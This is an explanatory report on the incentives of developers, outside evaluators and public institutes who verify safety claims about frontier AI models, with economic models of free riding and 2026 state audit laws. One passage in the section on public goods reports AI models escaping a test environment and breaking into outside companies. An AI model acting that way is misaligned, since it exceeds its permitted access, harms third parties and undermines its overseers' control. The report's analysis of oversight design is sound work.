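# Incentives of auditors when several parties verify a frontier AI system

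## What is verified, by whom, and what each party gains

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Before a developer releases one, its own staff, outside organisations that specialise in testing, and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) may all check whether the model is safe. Each pays for its own checks, but finding a fault also helps the others and the public, so each has some reason to check less when it knows the others are checking. The problem became practical for AI in 2026, when US states began writing outside audits into law.

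### One claim and three checkers

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of frontier developers, gives an example of the safety claims that outsiders review: that a model "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". A claim here is a statement that somebody can check, and a fault is a fact that makes it false.

The developer's staff check first, in the two-stage process that the Forum describes. They test what the model can do, for instance whether it can answer questions about the laboratory steps that experts regard as the bottleneck in making a weapon. If the results are worrying, the developer adds safeguards and staff test whether they hold. The claim can fail because the capability tests may have measured the wrong thing (a test of pathogen knowledge may pick up ordinary microbiology and miss the skills that a weapon requires) or because a determined user may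 find a way around the safeguards.

An outside evaluator can then do several rather different jobs:

- It can re-run the developer's tests, which catches mistakes in how staff ran or scored them.
- It can review the test designs and the reasoning from results to conclusion. This exposes a badly chosen test, but not a bug that only shows up when the test runs.
- It can attack the safeguards with methods of its own.
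- It can lend the developer expertise or extra hands, in which case it is hardly checking the developer's claim at all.

The Forum counts all of these as third-party assessment, so the label tells a reader little about how hard anyone looked for a fault.

The time an evaluator gets also limits what it can verify. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release. It cut the scope of its assessment to fit and then got four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard according to which an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Without the disclosure, outsiders would have known that a specialist had tested Astra, but not how much testing it had done.

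Public institutes are the third group of verifiers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models before release and found safety issues that the developers then fixed. The paper proposes outside audits, and several of its many authors work for organisations that evaluate models. Public institutes may also know things that developers do not. The Frontier Model Forum considers outsiders particularly useful in classified areas, where developers may lack the data. A government body is the obvious candidate for biological weapons.

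Even if all three find nothing, they have supported the claim only for the version they tested. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding should apply only to a stated version, use and set of conditions, and that an updated model needs a new review.

### Verification, evaluation and audit

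People in the field use the words *verification*, *evaluation* and *assessment* loosely. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Assessment covers both. For example, counting how many laboratory questions a model answers correctly is evaluation, while deciding whether the count supports the biological weapons claim is verification.

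An *audit* is a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, so that others can rely on the information or know that the organisation meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with outside evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep, secure access to non-public information. Under this definition, a test of the public version of a chatbot is an evaluation and falls well short of an audit.

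Their definition of an audit deliberately leaves open how much effort the auditor makes, so they propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, which they regard as the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible. Two audits of the same claim can therefore differ greatly in what they would catch.

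Below, a *verifier* is any party that checks a claim, including the developer's own team. An *evaluator* is an organisation outside both the developer and the government, and people call it an auditor when it reports on whether a standard has been met. A *regulator* is any public body that tests models, licenses evaluators or enforces rules on developers. This includes testing institutes that cannot stop a release.

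### What each party stands to gain and lose

A developer gains from finding a fault early, because repairing a model before release usually costs less than an incident after it. Brundage and colleagues add that a rigorous audit can win over cautious customers and supply evidence in court. But a fault found in the last week before launch also threatens the launch date, and they describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. If nobody finds a fault, the model ships on time and the claim stands. How much an undiscovered fault matters to the developer depends on whether it will surface later and whether anyone can trace the harm back. The developer has little commercial reason to look for faults that would harm third parties and be hard to attribute.

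Checking also takes staff time and computing power, and a careful developer spends more of both than a careless rival that makes the same claim. This may help explain why some developers ask for mandatory testing. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that it was not yet obvious what kind of testing regime would be appropriate. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory testing by a qualified third party for the risks of cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, as quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators. Amodei's stated reason is that the dangers have arrived. A mandate would also require Anthropic's competitors to spend time and computing power on testing, and he could have both motives.

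The more a clean report protects a developer in court, the more the developer will want one, and the less it will care how the evaluator reached it. California's legislature greatly weakened this protection while drafting SB 813, its 2026 law on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. The successive drafts appear in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An early draft made certification an affirmative defence, which could defeat a claim for injury outright. A later one created a presumption that the certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the enacted text, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a lenient certificate protects a developer much less than it would have under the earlier drafts.

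Finding a serious fault is an evaluator's best advertisement, but it can also annoy the company that decides whether the evaluator gets to test the next model. NPR reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR says it otherwise takes no payment from AI companies or their staff, so refusing fees does not remove its dependence on them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. An evaluator could lose access by reporting a finding bluntly, though none of this shows that METR or anyone else has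 softened one.

An evaluator that finds nothing keeps its access to the system and its good relations with the developer. It suffers only if somebody later discovers a fault and asks why the evaluator missed it. Each day of testing also takes up the time of scarce specialists. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many people with the right skills have worked with, or for, the companies they would have to judge.

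A regulator has no launch date to protect, but it has to justify its mandate, has a small staff and risks public blame. Finding a fault before release helps it show that it is needed. Missing a fault in a model it examined is probably worse for it than the same fault in a model it never saw, so officials have a motive to test narrowly or to disclaim what they approve. California's SB 813, for example, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish a notice that its criteria for IVOs are not an endorsement of any AI system.

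Short staffing has a similar effect. Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors partly on the grounds that nobody should have to rely entirely on governments for the necessary expertise and capacity. The easiest course for an overstretched agency is to accept work that others have already done. SB 813 directs California's agency to structure its requirements, where practicable, to accept audits that developers obtained to satisfy similar rules elsewhere. This spares everyone duplicate paperwork, but it also means that one examination can take the place of two.

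### Four ideas from economics

*Moral hazard* arises when people take less care because others bear the consequences and cannot see how much care they took. An evaluator that searched for a month and one that searched for an afternoon can both report that they found no sign that the system helps with biological weapons, and readers cannot tell from the reports which search was longer. Disclosures like SecureBio's reduce the hazard a little because they reveal how many days the evaluator had, though not how well its staff used them.

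A *public good* is something that people enjoy whether or not they paid for it, and that one person's enjoyment does not use up. Knowledge of a fault often works this way. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026, *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*). OpenAI's disclosure led a competitor to find faults it had overlooked, and OpenAI earned nothing from that. Freedman and Hadfield draw a different lesson, that the public knew of these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. This holds for Anthropic's breaches but a little less well for OpenAI's, because by their own account Hugging Face's security team had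 also noticed something suspicious.

*Free riding* means doing less because one benefits from others' work anyway. An example with invented numbers shows how it can arise even between honest verifiers. Suppose an evaluator and a public institute both believe a model has a serious fault. A thorough search costs either of them 4 units and has a 60% chance of finding the fault. A discovery is worth 10 units to each, whoever makes it.

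If the institute does nothing, the evaluator can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 units from a search that costs 4, so it searches. Now suppose that the institute is already searching. If their searches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them finds the fault, called *joint detection*, is

1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.84.

A second search, by the evaluator, would raise joint detection from 60% to 84%. Those 24 percentage points are worth 2.4 units to the evaluator, but the search costs it 4, so it does better not to search. The institute would also gain 2.4 units, however, so the search would be worth 4.8 units to the two combined, more than its cost even before counting the benefit to the public.

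An *equilibrium* is a situation in which no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In the equilibrium here, one party searches, the other does not, and joint detection stays at 60%. Each would rather not be the searcher, who nets 2 units while the other party gets 6. The outcome is worse if each wrongly assumes that the other will search, because then neither does.

Changing the payoffs can change the outcome. If each verifier receives an extra 3 units whenever its own search finds the fault, the second search brings 2.4 + (0.6 × 3) = 4.2 units, just above its cost, so both verifiers search. The independence assumption matters just as much, because a second verifier that repeats the first one's test and misses the same faults adds much less than 24 points.

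### What the law requires in late 2026

Almost all outside checking of frontier models is still voluntary. NPR reported in late September 2026, at the time of the White House accord, that no law required outside evaluation. That is true of laws in force, but Illinois has enacted a requirement that starts in 2028.

The entries below for California and Illinois are based on the enacted bills and law firms' summaries. Those for Connecticut and Congress come from Kalkar and colleagues' survey of US measures as of October 2026, and those for the accord and the EU come from NPR.

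| Measure | Status | Outside checking of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Compulsory annual audit of large frontier developers from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Voluntary; the state must have criteria for IVOs by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Voluntary for developers; auditors must register from 1 January 2029 |
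| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Would be compulsory every six months for very large developers |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Proposes audits twice a year |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Voluntary pledge |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In operation | Recommended, not compulsory |

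Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI. It resembles earlier laws in California and New York that make large developers publish their safety frameworks. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) identifies the audit as the main difference. The audit duty starts a year after the rest of the Act (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The auditor must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but Kalkar and colleagues list no public body responsible for deciding who qualifies. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that the profession the statute describes does not exist yet.

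California started with the auditors instead. SB 813 creates a process for designating IVOs and expressly states that developers do not have to hire one. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars unregistered people from selling or conducting the audits it covers. The bill summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so a later job with the company remains a possible gain for the auditor.

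SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs in order to comply with state law. Testing whether a model will give biological weapons advice may therefore not count as a covered audit, unless the test is part of checking such a control. California does not have to open its register until a year after Illinois's audit duty begins, so firms that no state has vetted may carry out the first compulsory audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, still told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", and she expects California's laws to prepare the ground for mandates elsewhere.

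Under Connecticut's pilot, approved IVOs assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. A company that passes can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which gives developers a reason to take part. Whether this encourages careful checking depends on how much weight courts give the result, which is also why the successive drafts of SB 813 mattered.

Congress has passed nothing so far. The FRONTIER AI Act would have the Department of Commerce license the IVOs that assess the largest developers. Freedman and Hadfield support it, though Freedman has a stake in the idea because Fathom also sponsored SB 813. The Great American AI Act draft would have CAISI license IVOs and would override some state AI laws. It would also make IVOs immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. An IVO that missed a fault through carelessness could still lose its licence or reputation,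 but nobody could sue it, which would remove a penalty that might have made it search harder.

The White House accord is not legally binding. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they would do more of this. Signing the EU's code of practice is also voluntary. Until 2028, then, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can generally look for another evaluator or do without one.

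## How much each verifier checks as the group grows

In the example above, the evaluator and the public institute could only search thoroughly or not at all. Real verifiers can also spend three days instead of ten, or run two test suites instead of five. When effort can vary like this, adding a verifier sometimes lowers the chance that anyone finds the fault, even if every verifier is competent and wants the fault found.

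### A worked example with variable effort

Suppose n identical verifiers examine the same claim. Each chooses an effort e, defined as its chance of finding a fault if one exists, at a cost of e²/2. The cost rises faster than the effort: going from a 40% chance to 50% costs 0.045 units, while going from 80% to 90% costs 0.085. If at least one verifier finds the fault, all of them benefit. Let k be the value of a discovery to each verifier, multiplied by the chance that a fault exists. The verifiers search at the same time, cannot see each other's effort, and succeed or fail independently. All the numbers are invented.

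Each verifier compares the benefit of a little more effort with its cost:

- Its own search only matters if the other n − 1 verifiers all miss the fault, which happens with probability (1 − e)^(n−1).
- A small increase in effort, d, is therefore worth k(1 − e)^(n−1) × d.
- The same increase costs e × d.

The verifier stops where the two are equal, so in equilibrium

e = k(1 − e)^(n−1), and joint detection is 1 − (1 − e)^n.

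With k = 0.8, a lone verifier chooses an effort of 0.8. With two verifiers, the condition becomes e = 0.8(1 − e), so each chooses e = 0.8/1.8 = 0.44. Both miss the fault with probability 0.56 × 0.56 = 0.31, so together they catch it with probability 0.69, compared with 0.8 for the lone verifier. The table gives the results for larger groups and for a much lower k.

| Verifiers | Effort of each, k = 0.8 | Joint detection, k = 0.8 | Effort of each, k = 0.2 | Joint detection, k = 0.2 |
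|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.60 |

At k = 0.8, two verifiers find the fault less often than one, and it takes eight to do better than one. At k = 0.2, every additional verifier helps, although each one still checks less as the group grows.

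The difference follows from the formula for the chance that everybody misses. Because (1 − e)^(n−1) equals e/k in equilibrium, that chance is e(1 − e)/k, which is highest when e is one half. Adding a second verifier lowers effort from 0.80 to 0.44, and most of that drop is above one half, where less effort means more missed faults. Below one half, the extra searches more than make up for the lower effort. A group misses fewer faults than a lone verifier only once each member's effort is below 1 − k, which is 0.2 here. Effort is still just above 0.2 with seven verifiers and falls below it with eight.

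Two verifiers do worse than one only if k is above about 0.62, meaning that one verifier working alone would find the fault more than 62% of the time. Outsiders cannot work out k from an evaluator's accounts, so the fall from 0.80 to 0.69 shows what can happen but is not a forecast. Such a fall is most plausible for a serious risk that a verifier with sole responsibility would work hard to find. A verifier that trusts the developer to have few faults has a low k, even if a fault would be very harmful. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect when one AI model audits another. Heavier penalties can improve the audited model's behaviour, which weakens the auditor's reason to audit.

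Part of the shortfall arises, as in the earlier example, because each verifier ignores the other's gain. Suppose two verifiers with k = 0.8 agree to search equally hard, at whatever level is best for them jointly. They then count a discovery as worth 1.6, and each chooses an effort of 0.62. Joint detection rises to 0.85, and each ends up with 0.49 units after costs instead of 0.45. In the model, their combined gain would be higher still if one searched until it was certain and the other did nothing, but only because the assumed cost function puts the cost of certainty at just half a unit. The equal-effort figures are the more useful comparison because no search of a frontier model can achieve certainty.

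### Easy faults and hard faults

Two published models reach the same turning point with more general costs. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models a team that guards a system against errors, where every member is punished if an error gets through. Each member always does less as the team grows. The chance that an error gets through falls only if the marginal cost of monitoring is sensitive enough to effort (its elasticity with respect to a member's chance of missing the error must be above 1). In that case, a small cut in effort lowers the marginal cost a lot, so nobody cuts very far. With the quadratic cost used above, Cheng's condition holds exactly when effort is below one half.

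*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg 2025) studies voters who can spend effort on finding out a fact and who tell their contacts if they succeed. The results depend on the chance that a little more effort will reveal a fact not yet found, divided by the cost of that effort. If this ratio falls as people search longer, better-connected voters are more likely to learn the fact. If it rises, they are less likely to, because each of them relies on the others and stops before the productive part of the search. Ginzburg interprets a falling ratio as a fact that is easy to verify and a rising ratio as one that is hard to verify.

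An error in a scoring script is probably an easy fault to find, since anyone who re-runs the tests may notice it quickly. A way around a biological safeguard that only appears after weeks of varied attacks is a hard one. If Ginzburg's result carries over to AI, a large group of evaluators would be good at finding the scoring error but could be worse than a small group at finding the way around the safeguard. A low number of reported faults would then be weak evidence that few hard ones remain.

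Both Ginzburg's model and the worked example assume that whoever finds the fault tells everybody. This is harmless in his setting because nobody loses by sharing. But if an evaluator may report only to the developer, a public institute has much less to free ride on. The institute then has reason to search harder, but work is repeated and others don't learn what the evaluator found.

### When even a small check is expensive

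The quadratic cost function makes large groups look more efficient than they are, because small searches cost almost nothing under it. In the example, eight verifiers together spend 0.14 units to reach a joint detection of 0.81, less than half of the 0.32 that a lone verifier spends to reach 0.80. In practice, even a small search may require an evaluator to negotiate access, find specialists and build a test environment before it can find any fault.

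*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses the opposite extreme, in which a check has a fixed cost and one check is enough. Each of n players either pays a cost c or does nothing. If at least one player pays, everyone gains b, which is more than c; otherwise, nobody gains anything.

Let q be the chance that any given verifier does not check. A verifier will only be undecided between checking and waiting if both are worth the same to it:

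b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), so q^(n−1) = c/b.

The chance that nobody checks is q^n, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If a check costs a fifth of what it is worth to each verifier, a lone verifier always checks, but the chance that nobody checks is 4% with two verifiers, 9% with three, 13% with five and 17% with ten. It approaches 20% as the group grows.

Each verifier checks with a probability of 80% in a group of two and 16% in a group of ten, so the average number of checks is about 1.6 or 1.7 whatever the size of the group. The verifiers don't gain from being in a larger group. Each is indifferent between checking and waiting, so each can expect exactly b − c, the same as if it had done the job alone. Somebody is less likely to check when checking costs more. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) uses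 a cost of half the benefit, for which the theory predicts that somebody acts 75% of the time in a group of two and 58% in a group of five.

The randomness can describe verifiers that are unsure what the others will do, even if none of them chooses at random. The same game has other equilibria in which exactly one verifier checks, as in the example with the evaluator and the institute. These are much better for detection, but the verifiers have to know which of them should check, and they can't agree on that in a single round without communication.

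The two models give different predictions for large groups. With variable effort, joint detection falls at first, then recovers and eventually approaches certainty, because even the hundredth verifier finds a little checking worthwhile. With a fixed cost, detection falls with every additional verifier, because each must do the whole check or none of it. Ginzburg shows that the volunteer's dilemma is a special case of his model, in which the chance of success jumps from zero to one at a certain level of effort. If that jump is even slightly gradual, a larger group can do either better or worse. He suggests this may explain why laboratory studies usually confirm that individuals do less in larger groups but not that the group fails more often.

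Which model fits depends on how much an evaluator must invest before it has any real chance of finding the fault. Reading a developer's published safety report and questioning its reasoning can take an afternoon or a month, so the variable-effort model fits reasonably well. Testing whether an AI system can guide a novice through laboratory work requires a large investment before the first result, so it is closer to Diekmann's case.

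### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

So far, all the verifiers have examined the same claim, and any of them could make up for the others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that individual contributions to a public good can combine in other ways. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied his idea to the reliability of computer systems and distinguished three cases:

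- *Total effort*: reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts.
- *Weakest link*: reliability depends on the lowest effort.
- *Best shot*: reliability depends on the highest effort.

Several verifiers that search the same claim independently fit the total-effort case if every hour of searching costs the same and has the same chance of revealing a fault that is still hidden. They search until another hour is not worth its cost, regardless of who worked the earlier hours. If a lone verifier would stop at a 0.80 chance of detecting the fault, ten identical verifiers would also stop at a joint chance of 0.80 and share the hours. Varian finds that, for identical agents in general, total effort stays constant as the group grows, while the efficient amount increases because more people would benefit.

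Varian shows that when the agents differ, the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. That agent may not be the one who can do the work at the lowest cost. Suppose a public institute cares four times as much about a fault as a specialist evaluator does, but an hour of its staff's time costs twice as much. The institute has the higher ratio, so it does the whole search, although the evaluator could have done it at half the cost.

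In the best-shot case, only the most thorough search counts. This happens when verifiers work through the same list of tests and some get further than others, so the longest search finds everything the shorter ones would. Again one party does all the work, but here that is also efficient, because a second search would add nothing.

Free riding disappears in the weakest-link case. If one party does less, the others cannot make up for it, so no one gains by leaving the work to them. Varian finds that identical agents then choose the efficient level, regardless of how many there are. Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted that free riding would be least in this case and greatest in the best-shot case, and their experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* confirmed this.

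For example, users might be able to reach a dangerous capability through the chat interface, the programming interface and a fine-tuned version of the model, with a different verifier responsible for each route. Someone who wants to misuse the model will take the route with the worst safeguards, so finding every weakness in the other two achieves little.

In a weakest-link arrangement, a verifier that expects another to do a poor job has no reason to do a better one, so everybody doing very little can also be an equilibrium. If the verifiers differ, the one with the least to gain relative to its cost determines how much effort the others make. Varian finds that reliability tends to fall as these groups grow, because a larger group is more likely to include a very weak member. In total-effort groups whose members' costs vary, reliability tends to rise with group size.

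The problem is milder when verifiers check claims about separate harms. If one evaluator alone checks the biological claim and another alone checks the cyber claim, a fault in either claim can do damage whether or not the other is sound. Neither evaluator can rely on the other, so each chooses the same effort as the lone verifier in the table, which is 0.80 when k = 0.8. That is more than the 0.69 that two verifiers achieve together on a shared claim. It is still less than everyone else would want, because each evaluator counts only its own benefit from a discovery.

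### Why sharing a reward does not solve the problem

A sponsor might try to raise effort by paying for results. Suppose it offers a total of 0.8 units for finding a fault, split equally among the verifiers no matter who finds it, and they gain nothing else from a discovery. With two verifiers, each stands to receive 0.4 and chooses an effort of 0.29, which makes joint detection 0.49. With five, joint detection is 0.42. Under this scheme, every additional verifier lowers joint detection because it also takes a share of the money.

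Dividing the money differently does not restore efficient effort. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) considers a team whose members choose their efforts privately and divide what they produce. Its central result is that if the members must receive the whole output between them, whatever its size, no rule for dividing it makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the proof in detail. At the efficient point, the last bit of effort costs a member as much as it adds to output. A member who slacks enough to reduce output by 1 therefore saves effort worth about 1, and only a pay cut of at least 1 will deter this. But nobody can tell who slacked, so the pay rule has to cut everyone's pay by at least 1. In a team of five, total pay would have to fall by at least 5 when output has fallen by only 1, which is impossible if total pay must always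 equal output.

If a fault is worth 0.8, the efficient effort for two verifiers is 0.44 each. To get both to choose that effort, the sponsor has to promise each of them the full 0.8, and so pay 1.6 for a discovery worth 0.8. Promising the whole 0.8 to a single named verifier stays within the budget and gives a joint detection probability of 0.80. The surplus after search costs is then 0.32, slightly more than the 0.31 from an equal split but less than the efficient 0.36.

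Border also explains that the rule can solve this problem by paying each member a fixed amount, more than its effort costs, if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing if it falls short. Someone outside the team then has to keep the unpaid money. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, warns that such contracts do not generally achieve efficient effort if the members dislike risk. A small evaluator that could lose its entire fee because of another member's mistake probably dislikes risk.

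Holmström's result also depends on having a single measure of output. *Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, gives a condition under which several measures make efficiency compatible with a balanced budget. If each member chooses a single level of effort, a team of five generally needs at least two separate measures, and a team of two needs at least three. A sponsor that records results separately for biological, cyber and loss-of-control tests has more measures to use than one that records only whether an incident occurred.

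Verifiers also differ from Holmström's team in that a report of a fault normally names the organisation that found it, so a sponsor can reward the finder. The sponsor still cannot see how hard the others looked. When nobody reports anything, which is common, the sponsor cannot tell how hard any of the verifiers looked, as in Holmström's model.

### What changes if the assumptions fail

Real verifiers are not identical, and differences between them can improve detection. Suppose a discovery is worth 0.8 to one verifier and 0.4 to the other. In equilibrium, the first chooses an effort of 0.71 and the second 0.12, for a joint detection probability of 0.74. If a discovery were worth 0.8 to both, the probability would be 0.69. Detection is higher in the unequal case because the first verifier expects little from the second and so works harder.

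Przepiorka and Diekmann make a similar point about the volunteer's dilemma. If one player has a lower cost of acting than the rest, theory favours the equilibrium in which that player always acts and the others never do, so group size stops mattering. Groups in their laboratory experiment moved towards this equilibrium.

The developer can often check a frontier AI system most easily, because it has full access to the model and staff who already know it. If outsiders leave the work to whoever can do it most easily, they will often be relying on a party that wants to keep its launch date. The theory predicts only that somebody will search, and it assumes that whoever finds the fault wants the others to know.

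The assumption that verifiers cannot see each other's effort also matters, because the developer's staff usually go first and outsiders may learn what they did. Varian finds that in the total-effort case, reliability never improves when agents act in turn and can fall. The first agent can deliberately do nothing and leave the work to the second, even if the second cares less. He therefore recommends that the party with the lower ratio of benefit to cost go first.

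With the rising costs of the worked example, detection improves when the verifiers move in turn. The first of two identical verifiers still does nothing, but the second behaves as if it were alone, and joint detection rises from 0.69 to 0.80. This only works if the second verifier knows how much effort the first one made. If a developer searches with an effort of 0.44 but convinces the evaluator that it was 0.80, the evaluator chooses 0.16 and joint detection falls to 0.53. A developer that exaggerates its own testing can therefore weaken the outside check, which is a good reason to disclose days worked and tests run.

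The same organisations also meet again at the next release. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) summarises the standard theory: when hidden effort is the only problem, repeated play can make efficient effort possible, because people who slack lose later bonuses or cooperation. In the worked example, two verifiers could each sustain the better effort of 0.62 if both knew that slacking would permanently return them to 0.44. A verifier that slacks once gains 0.05 units now and loses 0.04 at every later release, so cooperation lasts if each values the next release at least 55% as much as the present one. But each must be able to find out afterwards how hard the other searched. A missed fault may take years to surface, and even then it shows only that every verifier missed it, not how hard each one searched.

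In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) estimate that 15% to 36% of the participants in their experiment would rather do the job themselves than have someone else do it. The share was highest when helping cost little and the helper received public recognition. Evaluators also value the credit for a discovery, though organisations are not individuals in a laboratory.

Suppose that the verifier who finds the fault gains a private benefit of 0.2, a quarter of the shared benefit, on top of the shared one. Two verifiers then choose an effort of 0.56 each, and joint detection returns to 0.80. If the finder instead loses 0.2 because the developer is less likely to invite it back, effort falls to 0.33 each and joint detection to 0.56. The evaluators in Section 1 face both possibilities, so whether reputation helps depends on whether the public or the developer matters more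 to them.

All these figures assume that verifiers make independent mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit other AI systems, shows that if two auditors each miss a fault with probability p, the chance that both miss it rises from p² when their misses are independent to p when they are perfectly correlated. For the two verifiers who each find the fault 44% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the chance that at least one finds it from 69% to 57%, even if neither changes its effort.

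The paper also borrows a formula from survey sampling. If every pair of n auditors has a correlation ρ between their misses, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent auditors. At a correlation of 0.5, five auditors count as 1.7 and ten as 1.8, and no number of them ever counts as more than two. The formula compares the variability of average results, so it is only a rough guide to the chance that everyone misses a fault. A simpler argument in the same paper sets a firm limit. If there is a 10% chance that a flaw in a shared tool makes every auditor miss the fault, joint detection cannot exceed 90%, however many auditors use the tool and however hard they work.

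Research on guarding nuclear sites suggests that shared failures may do more damage than free riding. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warns that adding guards can make a site less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates the ways Sagan thought this could happen. The extra hiring was inefficient because guards relied on one another, but security fell because of common-mode errors, which are single failures that disable the whole system. In the simulation, these errors came from infiltrators, who became more likely as the force grew faster than managers could supervise it. Similarly, each outside evaluator with access to an unreleased model adds a place from which it could leak, and thorough checks by the other evaluators don't prevent that.

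## What experiments and past audits show about shared checking

Economic theory predicts that each verifier will check less when others check the same claim, but it doesn't settle whether the group will find more faults than one verifier would alone. Experiments can test both if they measure individual effort and group results separately, because a pair may cover more than either person would alone even if each does 25% less.

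Psychologists call it *social loafing* when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. Unlike free riding, it need not be a calculated choice, and it can happen even when nobody gains by slacking.

### Two people monitoring one machine

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) tested 36 people, nearly all students, in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. Each participant ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and monitored an automated system that diagnosed a reaction chamber's state and proposed what to do. Checking a diagnosis meant opening two raw readings while the other two tasks waited. The system made 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes.

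Some participants worked alone. The others had a partner at the next workstation who checked the same diagnoses, and they knew that only the pair's combined result would count. Partners could not see or talk to each other.

| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 (78%) |
| One person with a partner | 85 (59%) |
| At least one member of a pair | 125 (87%) |

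People with a partner checked 25% less than people working alone, and a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.03). Together, the pairs checked 11% more diagnoses than a person working alone, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.18). Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing cancelled the benefit of the second person. Their data don't justify so strong a conclusion, because a study of this size can miss a modest gain. Their test also seems to count each pair's result twice, once for each member, which would make the comparison look more precise than it was.

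Loafing greatly reduced the pairs' coverage. If both partners had worked as hard as a lone person and had picked diagnoses independently, they would have covered about 95% of them, or 137. The pairs achieved roughly half of that possible gain over a lone person. They still did much better than the variable-effort model in Section 2 predicts, which for a lone effort of 78% is only 44% from each partner and joint coverage of 68%. One reason may be that the participants received a flat 15 euros or course credit, so they had no money to gain from checking or slacking.

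The pairs' advantage was clearest in about the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked slightly more as they gained practice, people with partners checked slightly less, and the difference almost disappeared. Nobody knows whether the decline would continue over weeks, but verifiers who work together on successive releases have plenty of time to get used to each other.

The automated system never failed in this experiment, so the figures measure how much people checked, not how many faults they found. According to Cymek and colleagues, Domeinski and colleagues (2007) had already found in a similar simulation that people with a partner made fewer checks and were more likely to overlook a failure. But people working alone in that study performed so close to the maximum that pairs had little room to do better, so the study could not show whether a second person helps.

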